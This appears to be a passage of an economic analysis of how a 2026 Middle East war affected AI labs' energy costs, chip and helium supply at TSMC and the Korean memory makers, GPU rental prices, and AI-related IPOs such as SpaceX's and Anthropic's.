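Olson thought the labs could cope with expensive energy partly because inference uses much less than training and is easier to manage. That is true of a single request, which takes a few seconds of work on a small number of chips, but not of all requests together.

OpenAI used about half its computing power for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's data centers had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year. If the split was still even, inference used nearly a gigawatt of it, and the electricity would cost about $560 million a year at Epoch AI's price and rate of use. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, of which $2.7 billion, or 40%, went to inference, based on figures Epoch AI took from The Information.

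Inference was a smaller part of the total in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on it that year, compared with $4 billion on training and research. As the labs gain customers, inference, which Olson expected them to rely on during a crisis, becomes a larger part of their energy use.

Across the industry, inference probably uses more power than training. Brookings, an American think tank, cites modeling by the International Energy Agency in which servers for AI run "predominantly inference." *Photons = Tokens* puts inference's share of AI's electricity at 60% to 70% in 2024, up from about a third in 2023. Such a large jump in one year suggests that the two estimates were made using different methods.

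The industry's share can be higher than the labs' because the leading developers, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most other companies have more reason to run finished models than to train new ones.

Training is easier than inference to move or postpone when power prices rise. A lab can train a model wherever electricity is cheap, and can save its progress and pause for a few hours if the grid is short of power. Inference is harder to postpone because users expect an answer at once, even when power is most expensive. But it can run at many smaller sites, so a shortage in one region need not stop it.

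Delaying a new model would also save little electricity if the lab kept the same chips running for inference. A lab would have had good reason to do that in 2026, because demand for tokens was outgrowing supply and the extra inference could bring in more revenue.

### Who pays when power becomes more expensive

The company that runs a data center normally receives the electricity bill first. Its contracts determine how much of an increase it can pass on, and how soon.

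Cloud providers usually charge an hourly price per chip that includes electricity. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs mostly rent large clusters for four or five years, while smaller customers sign for shorter periods. If the price is fixed, the provider bears any rise in power costs until the contract ends. An owner that rents out an H100 for $2.35 an hour and spends $1.17 on it keeps $1.18. Doubling the power price would reduce that by 14 cents, or 12%. Olson was right that such an owner is more directly exposed to power prices than its customer.

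Higher power prices can hurt the owner of the chips more than the owner of the building. Many cloud companies install their own servers in someone else's data center, and their leases usually make them pay for the electricity they use. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives a typical North American rent of $196 per kilowatt a month in late 2025, or $2,352 a year. At June's average industrial power price, the electricity to run one kilowatt of equipment all year would add about $800. If that price doubled, the tenant's combined bill would rise by a quarter, while the landlord's income would stay the same.

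A fixed-price contract can also end early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data center in Memphis, under a contract that runs until May 2029. But either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC. If electricity is 6% of the fee, a doubling of the power price would cost SpaceX about $75 million more a month. SpaceX could threaten to end the contract unless Anthropic paid more, though rising data center rents elsewhere would give it a stronger reason to do so.

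Anthropic is also moving closer to the position of a data center owner. Around the end of September, it began signing leases for data centers that its partners will power and manage. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. If Anthropic has to pay for electricity under those leases, it will be directly exposed to energy prices, which Olson thought the labs were not.

Finally, a lab could make users pay, either by raising its price per token or by allowing less use for the same subscription price. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which limits how far it can go. SemiAnalysis thinks customers will accept higher prices because AI tools are worth so much more than they cost. An increase of 3% or less would barely test either view, and a lab might accept a smaller margin instead.

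### Why chip rents rose in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It passed $2 in late January, a month before the war, and rose another 15% to 20% in February. The 65-cent increase is more than four times what the chip's electricity costs per hour, so even a doubling of the power price could explain only a small part of it.

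SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. Programmers were using AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code much more, and image and video generators also needed a lot of computing power. Meanwhile, some types of computer memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

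Another price rise fits the timing of the war better, but it was too large for power costs to explain. On the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract, Nvidia's B200 chip cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. The increase of $2.64 is more than ten times the hourly cost of powering a chip of this generation, and American gas became cheaper over the same period. The venture capitalist Tunguz found that the price jumps coincided with major new model releases. This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence on demand.

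Rents stayed high later in the year. Digital Citizen reported over the summer that H100 rents had risen from just under $2 in January to between $2 and $3, and B200 rents from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. These B200 figures are higher than Tunguz's spring figures, probably because they come from a different part of the market.

Renting an H100 in October cost from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, depending on the provider, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher has since updated. The difference between the highest and lowest price is about 40 times the hourly cost of the chip's power.

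A shortage of computing power can cost an AI lab much more than a rise in power prices. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. The company attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power, according to the research firm Sacra. Doubling the power price would have added about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

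No published study appears to separate the war's effect on chip rents from the effects of demand and scarce hardware. The size of the power bill limits the direct effect of energy prices, but the war could also have raised rents by making chips or memory harder to produce. Memory matters especially because it made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

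### What happened to the price of using a model

Model prices are harder to compare over time, because a new model may do more with each token or need more tokens for the same task. *Photons = Tokens* cites a 2024 estimate that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, less than a week of progress would cancel out a 3% cost increase from a doubling of the power price.

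The price of the best available model may not fall as fast, because labs replace their old models with more capable ones. SemiAnalysis's average in March was $5 per million tokens, while GLM 5.1, a good, recent open model from China, cost about 6 cents per million tokens to run on GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. Leading models may need much more computing per token, and their prices also have to help pay for research. But the gap is so large that competition and customers' willingness to pay affect a leading model's price far more than electricity costs do.

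## Could the war stop the supply of AI chips?

The war did not stop the production of AI chips in 2026, although it cut off about 30% of the world's supply of helium, which chip plants need. TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix reported record profits for the third quarter. Processors and memory were scarce all year, but mainly because demand grew faster than companies could build plants.

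### What chip plants take from the region

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory that supplies the processor with data. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, and packages them with the memory. Two of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Plants in South Korea produce about 80% of the world's HBM, according to the newsletter *Data to start your week helium special* (2026). A long stoppage in either country would leave new data centers without chips.

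Both countries get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, which they import as LNG. Olson said that the Middle East supplied a third of all Taiwan's fuel. If it supplied the same share of Taiwan's LNG, losing the Gulf's cargoes would have cut Taiwan's electricity supply by 10% to 13%.

Taiwan and South Korea depended much more on the Gulf for helium. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar (Tom's Hardware, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*).

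Chipmakers also use sulfur and bromine. Refineries and gas plants in the Gulf remove sulfur from fuel, and chemical companies turn it into sulfuric acid, which cleans wafers. Bromine is used to make a gas that etches silicon. Moody's named Israel as the bromine supplier of concern. Israeli bromine does not have to pass through Hormuz, so Iran could cut it off only by hitting Israel's plants or ports. There is much less public evidence about these two materials than about helium.

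### What helium does in a plant

In one common etching process, a hot, electrically charged gas cuts patterns into a silicon wafer. Helium flows behind the wafer and carries heat away to prevent damage. Because helium does not react with other substances, it can also carry chemicals into a machine. Engineers also use it to find leaks, because its tiny atoms escape through gaps that other gases can't get through.

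The physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon could replace helium in some of these uses, but might cost 10,000 times as much. Plants can capture and reuse much of their helium, but almost none of the helium they use to detect leaks.

Helium is hard to store because it becomes liquid only at about −269°C. Suppliers ship it overseas as a liquid in insulated containers, where it keeps for roughly 45 days before too much of it warms up, according to *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Helium gas keeps much longer in underground caverns. The gas company Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold half a year's world demand, but suppliers would still have to ship that helium in containers to reach chip plants in Taiwan.

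The world had a small helium surplus when the war began. Lichtenberg, citing Moody's, puts supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic meters and demand at 170 million. Without Qatar's 30%, about 129 million cubic meters remained, 41 million less than demand. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, or roughly 41 million cubic meters. For them to get their full supply, everyone else would have had to use about a third less.

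Balloons and welding make up 25% of American helium demand, and the newsletter predicted that suppliers would cut those uses first. If the share is similar worldwide, ending both would have closed the whole gap. Welders could hardly stop using helium completely, but much of the supply goes to uses less valuable than making chips.

### TSMC's power bill

TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's consumption, according to Epoch AI's April essay. That is equivalent to 2.9 gigawatts running around the clock. Industrial customers paid an average of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, which is 11 to 12 US cents:

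25 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.12 = $3 billion

This is the basis for Josh You's figure of under 3% of revenue. TSMC's 2024 revenue was about $90 billion, so the share was slightly above 3%, but the difference does not affect the argument.

TSMC has since grown so much that its power bill matters even less. Its revenue is on course for about $176 billion in 2026, based on three quarters of results and its forecast for the fourth. If the price of power rose tenfold, the 2024 bill would grow by $27 billion, about a quarter of the operating profit TSMC would earn this year at its recent margins. If TSMC now uses 50% more power than in 2024, the same price rise would take about 40% of that profit, and the plants would still be worth running.

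High prices alone would therefore not stop production. Josh You concluded that this would take a "truly catastrophic, not just severe" energy shortage, in which Taiwan could not keep the plants supplied at any price. If Taiwan lost 13% of its electricity and protected TSMC completely, all other customers would have to use about 14% less, which would be painful but possible. The government would have to exempt chip plants from rotating blackouts, because even a brief power cut can ruin wafers.

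Taiwan's government said an unnamed "major" LNG producer had promised to meet the island's needs. By mid-April, the government had secured enough LNG to last through at least May, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### The warnings of March and April

Olson expected chip output to take months to recover fully, and many others were also worried in March. Qatar's gas complex stopped work on 2 March, more than two weeks before Iranian missiles damaged it. On 18 March, DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) warned that the helium shortage could slow chip production worldwide. On 23 March, TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) reported that South Korea faced the greater danger.

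Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, compared the shortage to a tsunami "still a thousand miles offshore", according to Oman Observer. He thought it could take months to move the containers stranded at Hormuz, refill them elsewhere and deliver the helium. His warning was about the summer, so the calm of the first weeks was not evidence against it.

Moody's gave the best-known warning in April. Its AI specialist, David Pan, said that AI chips depended on Qatari helium, Israeli bromine and LNG tankers that all had to leave the Gulf through one narrow exit. By then Airgas, a subsidiary of the French gas company Air Liquide, had declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from making promised deliveries. The $650 billion in the headlines was the hyperscalers' planned spending in the United States, not a loss that Moody's predicted.

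Moody's also thought that stored helium, long-term contracts and recycling were containing the problem for the time being. Pan was right that nothing can replace helium on a large scale, but chipmakers only had to replace the share that came from Qatar, and other countries could supply that.

Some analysts were less worried from the start. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley said a disruption in the Strait would not automatically halt chip production but could raise power and material costs, according to IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought a long shortage might lead chipmakers to favor AI chips over less profitable products. In that case, makers of cars and household appliances would run short of chips before AI companies.

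Investors did not single out TSMC either. IntelliNews reported that its shares had fallen about 7% since the start of the war, while shares worldwide had fallen about 6%. South Korea's stock market dropped more than 12% on 4 March, its worst day ever, according to ORF Middle East's *Has the Iran war triggered another semiconductor crisis*. But the country imports a lot of energy, so investors had reasons to sell besides concern about chips.

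### Output at TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung

TSMC told investors on 16 April that it bought helium and hydrogen from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stocks. It expected no near-term effect on its operations, but it expected the prices of some chemicals and gases to rise. This might reduce its profits, though it could not yet estimate by how much.

The next table shows what followed. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, and operating margin also subtracts research and administration costs. The late 2025 figures are calculated from the changes TSMC reported in April.

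| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 33.7 | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 35.9 | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 40.2 | 67.7% | 60.3% |
| July–September 2026 | 46.7 | 66.4% | 58.7% |

The second-quarter figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The third-quarter revenue comes from Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026), and the third-quarter margins come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

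TSMC's gross margin fell slightly in the third quarter, but the war was probably not the reason. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the drop to larger shipments of chips made with TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometer. New processes are less profitable at first, and TSMC had predicted this effect in January, before the war began.

Rising revenue does not prove that a factory is making more, because a shortage can push up prices. But TSMC also reported using more of its production capacity in both the first and second quarters, and a company short of gas or electricity would have had to leave machines idle. Wafers take about three months to make, so a shortage in April or May would have reduced sales in the summer. However, TSMC (2026) announced that August revenue was 10.1% higher than July's and 53.3% higher than a year earlier.

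TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from more than 30% in April to slightly over 40% in July. It also raised its planned capital expenditure from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Its executives did not mention helium, LNG or the Middle East in their prepared remarks in July.

The war may still have made chips somewhat more expensive to produce. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told the BBC that inflation was raising costs, and he did not rule out higher prices, according to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*. If the war did raise TSMC's costs, savings elsewhere and fuller use of its plants have more than offset the increase.

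SK Hynix did even better, with a record third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), more than seven times that of a year earlier (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Most of this came from higher memory prices, so the profit is weak evidence of how much the company shipped. But SK Hynix was also shipping more of its newest HBM and planned to bring a plant in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of the year.

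The evidence for Samsung is less direct. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported ten weeks into the war that the feared shortage at the two Korean companies did not appear to have happened. In July, after an analyst asked about Samsung's profits from memory chips, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a South Korean competitor was making "a huge amount of money" and that he was jealous.

No chip plant is known to have closed for lack of helium. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, told Marketplace in early November that she had not heard of any closures. But the shortage affected some smaller companies. Polar Semiconductor, which makes chips in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

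### Where the helium came from

Chipmakers got through the first months of the war partly by using stored helium, though estimates of how much they had vary. Tom's Hardware cites a consultant who said chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth and a Taiwanese researcher who thought TSMC had enough for several months. Firstpost (2026) reported on 31 March that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' supply. The higher figures may include helium that suppliers were holding for chipmakers.

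Recycling makes a chipmaker's helium stock last longer. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights. A plant that recovers 80% needs only 20 liters of new helium for every 100 it uses, so its stock lasts five times as long as it would without recycling. At 90%, the stock lasts ten times as long. Samsung had also introduced a reuse system before the war, and it invested in using the system more widely.

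Even a six-month stock of helium at the end of March would have run out by the end of September if nobody had replenished it. In November, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace, yet chip plants were busier than before the war. New suppliers must therefore have replaced much of the missing helium.

Most of the replacement helium was probably American. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by mid-July all three were importing more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. TechInsights estimates that the United States and Canada supplied 46% of the world's helium in 2025. By Moody's figures, that is about 85 million cubic meters, twice what all chipmakers use. North America could have supplied the whole chip industry if its other customers had given up enough of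 their helium.

Russia imposed export controls on helium in April, according to ABC News' *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (2026). China followed with a temporary export ban on 10 July, two days after the ceasefire broke down. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the danger to supplies to pass quickly. Export bans are the main weakness in the argument that chipmakers can outbid other buyers for helium, because a high bid doesn't help if the seller's government forbids the sale.

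Helium became more expensive, but reports give few exact prices, perhaps because suppliers sell much of it under private contracts. Lichtenberg reported in April that spot prices had surged and that Samsung and SK Hynix were paying extra for American supplies. According to the newsletter, helium makes up 0.5% to 1% of a chip plant's costs, so tripling its price would raise total costs by 1% to 2%. TSMC's costs were about 40% of its revenue in the second quarter, so the increase would have lowered its operating margin by less than one percentage point.

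Asian chipmakers now depend on the United States rather than Qatar for helium. In *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, Wang (2026) describes this dependence as a new danger. The United States has less helium to draw on in a shortage because the government sold its national reserve in 2024. In October it designated helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers. A plant planned in Wyoming could add to supply, but such projects take time.

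### The memory shortage

Memory was in short supply throughout the war, but the shortage began earlier, and AI demand explains it better than the war does. Two BlackRock portfolio managers said chip component prices had risen 17-fold over the past year and called explanations based on supply "misplaced", Axios reported in April. They contrasted 2026 with 2020, when disrupted supply chains were the main cause of higher prices.

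In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 104.6 trillion won in revenue and 21.3 trillion in costs. A year earlier, it had about 24.4 trillion in revenue and 13.1 trillion in costs, calculated from the growth rates that Nam reports. Revenue therefore rose by about 80 trillion won and costs by about 8 trillion. Even if the war had caused the entire rise in costs, it would explain only about a tenth of the rise in revenue.

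A lack of helium could also have raised prices by limiting how much memory the plants made. SK Hynix gives other reasons for the shortage. It expects memory to stay scarce through 2030 because new generations are harder to make and plants take years to build, according to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Large customers also seem to expect a lasting shortage, since 14 have signed long-term contracts for more than half of the company's production capacity in 2027 and 2028. Some buyers may have ordered extra memory because they feared a wartime shortage, but there are no published figures on how much.

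TSMC also could not make enough chips to meet demand. Wei said in July that the company's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. TSMC responded by building more plants, investing an additional $100 billion in Arizona. The Arizona plants will also reduce the industry's dependence on Taiwan's imported fuel, but not for several years.

### Circuit boards

The war had a more visible effect on printed circuit boards, which connect the chips inside a server. A wartime disruption at Jubail, a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, reduced the supply of a high-purity resin used to make the boards. The Saudi company Sabic makes most of the world's supply of this resin, so board makers could not easily buy it elsewhere. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reports that the price of copper foil, another material in the boards, rose by about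 30%, and the cost of materials for some types of board by as much as 40%.

AI demand was already making these materials scarce before February, so the war does not explain the whole increase. Boards are a small part of a server's cost. If they made up 5% of the price and became 40% more expensive, the server would cost 2% more. A complete lack of boards would be far worse, since a server cannot run without them, but the reported effect by May was higher prices.

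## Did the war close the stock market to AI companies?

The war slowed American IPOs for about six weeks in the spring of 2026, but it did not close the stock market to AI companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, raised a record $75 billion in June, and Anthropic beat that record in November. In between, several smaller companies that supply data centers and power called off their listings, largely because investors would not pay the prices the companies wanted. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027.

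### Why volatile markets stop IPOs

A company going public announces a price range, presents itself to investors on a tour called a roadshow, and then sets the final price just before trading starts. This process exposes the company to market changes for about a month, according to ION Analytics' *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026). If share prices drop during that month, investors may no longer pay the announced price, and the company has to cut it or withdraw the offering.

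The VIX uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. It is an annual rate, so dividing it by the square root of 12 gives a typical monthly move, which is about 5.8% when the VIX is at 20 and 8.7% when it is at 30. Shares in a young technology company might move twice as much. At a VIX of 30, the company's value could easily change by 17% in the month before it first sold shares to the public.

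Investors want a discount for taking that risk. Suppose a company worth $10 billion wants to raise $1 billion. At full price it would sell a tenth of its shares, but at a 20% discount it would have to sell an eighth. Owners who can manage without the money often prefer to wait.

Disappointing IPOs also make later ones harder to sell. Seven of the ten largest US IPOs of the first quarter were trading below their offer price at the end of March, with a median decline of 28%, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (2026). Around the same time, the research firm Renaissance Capital reported that a string of disappointing IPOs had made investors more cautious.

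### The slowdown in the spring

The IPO market was already in trouble before the war. The brokerage Clear Street and the advertising company Liftoff paused their IPOs in February, just before they were due to price their shares. Investors were selling software shares at the time because they were worried about AI.

The war made conditions worse for companies planning to list. On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Middle East Conflict Presses IPO Hopefuls to Get Deals Done* (2026) reported that companies close to listing would probably go ahead, while those at an earlier stage were hesitating. US listings fell from 40 in February to 16 in March, according to the advisory firm Stout (2026). New filings also fell below February's level, although they usually rise in March. ION Analytics reports that this had last happened during the pandemic.

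Bankers blamed both the war and AI for the slowdown in IPOs. Evan Riley of the bank BNP Paribas said Iran had "thrown a wrench into things" and that disruption from AI had been pronounced. Michal Katz of Mizuho expected the IPO market to remain largely stalled until the two sides in the war began to negotiate.

The next table compares each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Except for the third quarter of 2026, the figures come from Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) and *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026) reports the third-quarter figures from the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which may count slightly differently.

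| Quarter | US IPOs in 2026 | Money raised in 2026 | US IPOs in 2025 | Money raised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 34 | $9.9 billion | 53 | $8.5 billion |
| April–June | 48 | $104.9 billion | 44 | $7.0 billion |
| July–September | 26 | $34 billion | 64 | $15.3 billion |

Over a third fewer companies went public in the first quarter than a year earlier, but they raised 16% more money. Renaissance Capital attributes the quarter's volatility to the fall in technology shares, tariffs, trouble in private credit and the war.

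The recovery in April helps separate the war from the other three. Basil and Srivastava (2026) reported for Reuters that the VIX fell below 20 in the week the ceasefire began, for the first time in over a month, so it had been high since around the start of the war. Several companies started their roadshows the following Monday, 13 April, even though the talks in Islamabad had just failed. Bloomberg's *Wave of $15 Billion US IPOs Runs Headlong Into War’s New Phase* (2026) put the value of the IPOs planned for the next few weeks at more than $15 billion.

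All five companies that went public that week priced in the upper half of their range and traded above their offer price. The largest, the ventilation company Madison Air, raised $2.2 billion. Renaissance Capital noted that the war was not over and that investors still did not know how AI would affect software companies. Since IPOs resumed while the doubts about software remained, the war probably caused much of the slowdown in March. Those doubts did keep many technology companies backed by venture capital out of the market for longer, and few went public in the second quarter.

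The war had a clearer effect on stock markets that depend more on the Gulf. Companies in the UAE postponed their IPOs until at least the second half of the year, according to EnterpriseAM's *UAE IPOs slip into wait-and-see mode as war hits execution* (2026). In India, which imports most of its oil, the payments company PhonePe paused a multibillion-dollar listing. Republic World's *War & Volatility* (2026) attributes the halt to the conflict and crude oil prices.

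### SpaceX and the chipmakers

The table shows what happened to the main AI-related companies that planned US or foreign listings in 2026.

| Company | Business | Raised or sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and the AI lab xAI | $75 billion | Listed 12 June, up 19% on the first day |
| Cerebras | AI chips | More than $1 billion | Listed between April and June |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | $26.5 billion | Listed in the US between July and September |
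| Holtec Nuclear | Nuclear power equipment | About $2 billion | Withdrew 25 September |
| Firmus | Data centers | A$7 billion | Withdrew 9 October |
| AirTrunk | Data centers | $1.5 billion | Reportedly paused 13 October |
| Anthropic | AI models | $81.3 billion | Listed 19 November, up 17% on the first day |
| OpenAI | AI models | Not announced | Plans to list in 2027 |

On 11 March, Schwab Network's *How AI IPOs Can Shake Markets* (2026) gave June as the reported date for SpaceX's stock market listing, and the company kept to that schedule. It filed confidentially around the start of April, before the ceasefire. It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, and its stated uses for the money include AI computing, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.7 trillion. The shares ended their first day at about $161,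 raising the company's value above $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026).

The offering raised more than all US IPOs of the previous two calendar years combined. It is imperfect evidence about AI labs, though, because investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business. The timing was also favorable, as the ceasefire was holding and the United States and Iran signed their memorandum five days later.

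In March, ION Analytics said Cerebras was among the companies that had filed to go public and were watching the market closely. Cerebras went public in the second quarter, so the war delayed it by a few months at most. Renaissance Capital says it led the nine IPOs other than SpaceX's that raised at least $1 billion that quarter, so it presumably raised more than Madison Air's $2.2 billion. Even without SpaceX, the quarter's IPOs raised about $30 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

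SK Hynix, already listed in South Korea, raised $26.5 billion in the third quarter by selling American depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares in the United States. In March, analysts had worried about the company's supplies of Qatari helium and imported gas, but the amount it raised suggests that investors no longer saw this as a serious danger.

### The cancellations in September and October

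SK Hynix raised 78% of the money in US listings in the third quarter. The other 25 companies together raised $7.5 billion, about half of what 64 companies had raised a year earlier. Coben's Financial Times column *لماذا يزدهر سوق الاكتتابات ويتراجع في الوقت نفسه؟* (2026) described the IPO market as booming and collapsing at the same time. It was booming in the amount of money raised, which reached $227.3 billion worldwide by early October, the most since 2021, according to Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026).

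The trouble was among smaller deals. On 22 September, Goswami's *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (2026) reported that the leading AI investments were holding up while deals further down the supply chain looked fragile. Four companies linked to AI postponed or withdrew their listings within about three weeks, according to *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

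Firmus, an Australian data center company, could not find enough buyers for its shares even when it considered cutting the price by 25%, from A$11 to A$8.25. Nvidia owned 7.2% of the company, and its customers included OpenAI and Meta. But Firmus wanted a valuation of A$44 billion, a 23-fold rise in a year. Only 42 of its planned 1,000 megawatts were in operation, and building the rest could bring its debt to $30 billion.

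AirTrunk had a much more mature business, with customers committed to over 800 megawatts, but its owner, the investment firm Blackstone, paused a plan to list some of its data centers in Singapore. Oura, a profitable smart-ring maker with only a loose connection to AI, had orders for about four times the shares on offer. It postponed its IPO on the day it was due to set the price, citing uncertainty in the IPO market. Huxiu reports that Oura and its investors could not agree on a valuation. Holtec said only that it no longer wanted to pursue an offering at that time.

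Huxiu blames high valuations and rising interest rates rather than the war. The Federal Reserve had raised its target rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September, which makes distant profits worth slightly less today. An investor who wants a 9% yearly return would pay $42.24 today for $100 in ten years. At 9.25%, the same investor would pay $41.28, or 2% less. One rate rise cannot explain why investors turned down Firmus at a 25% discount, so doubts about the company's value must have mattered more.

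The war may have contributed indirectly by raising inflation and therefore interest rates. Fighting had also resumed at the end of August. Adena Friedman, Nasdaq's chief executive, told investors on 22 October that some companies were "re-evaluating the timing of their IPOs". Biswas (2026), in *Nasdaq CEO flags ‘modest softening’ in IPO market*, mentions the escalating conflicts in the Middle East in connection with her remarks. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital focused instead on AI, and did not expect a major rebound by the end of the year unless enthusiasm for AI shares returned.

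### Anthropic's record IPO

By early April, Anthropic was reportedly considering a 2026 listing. It submitted a confidential draft filing on 1 June, and Anthropic (2026) said the IPO would depend on market conditions and other factors. Around September, ION Analytics thought the IPO could come as soon as October. The company published its filing on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026).

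Any delay was short, and Anthropic did not blame the war for it. US rules require a company that has filed confidentially to publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow. Anthropic started its roadshow on 10 November, exactly 15 days after publishing its filing.

Shares in AI, chip and data center companies fell sharply on 5 November, but the reported trigger was the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections, not events in the Gulf. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, the implied chance of an Anthropic IPO in 2026 fell from almost 90% before the elections to less than 60%, according to TMTPost's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？*

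CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026) warned that a poor reception for Anthropic's IPO could reduce investors' enthusiasm for AI generally. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Coben thought the IPO was "required to validate" the valuations of AI companies.

Anthropic and its seven founders first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised up to $64.4 billion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Anthropic then increased the offering to about 980 million shares and set the price at $83, above that range. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), up from $965 billion in its private funding round in May.

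Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and briefly reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97. The main US stock indexes fell to a seven-month low that day because investors were worried about AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

A lab was able to raise a record sum during the war, in a falling market, despite losing $104 billion between January and September, though a single charge accounted for much of that loss, according to Stan. This is hard to reconcile with the fragility view, in which the labs lose their funding along with everyone else. But investors were clearly nervous about AI as a whole, and one day of trading is weak evidence of how the shares will do later.

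### OpenAI's wait

OpenAI's plans have slipped further. In late March, Renaissance Capital still named it among the companies that expected to list in 2026. By 24 June it had filed confidentially. On 8 September, Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) described a listing that year as only a possibility, and by November OpenAI planned to list in 2027.

OpenAI has not publicly tied the change to the war. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he is right, market conditions were not the obstacle, but he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI will soon be selling such shares. OpenAI could also wait because it had closed its $122 billion private funding round in March.

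### Which companies could list

The spring slowdown delayed US listings, but they picked up again within weeks. In the autumn, investors bought shares in the best-known AI companies at high prices and turned away smaller ones.

According to ION Analytics, Kennedy argues that when fear about AI rises, young companies drop out first and more mature, profitable ones take their place. Firmus fits this explanation well. But AirTrunk was mature and Oura was profitable, and both stopped their listings, while Anthropic listed despite its losses. Demand for a few leading companies seems to have mattered more than age or profit.

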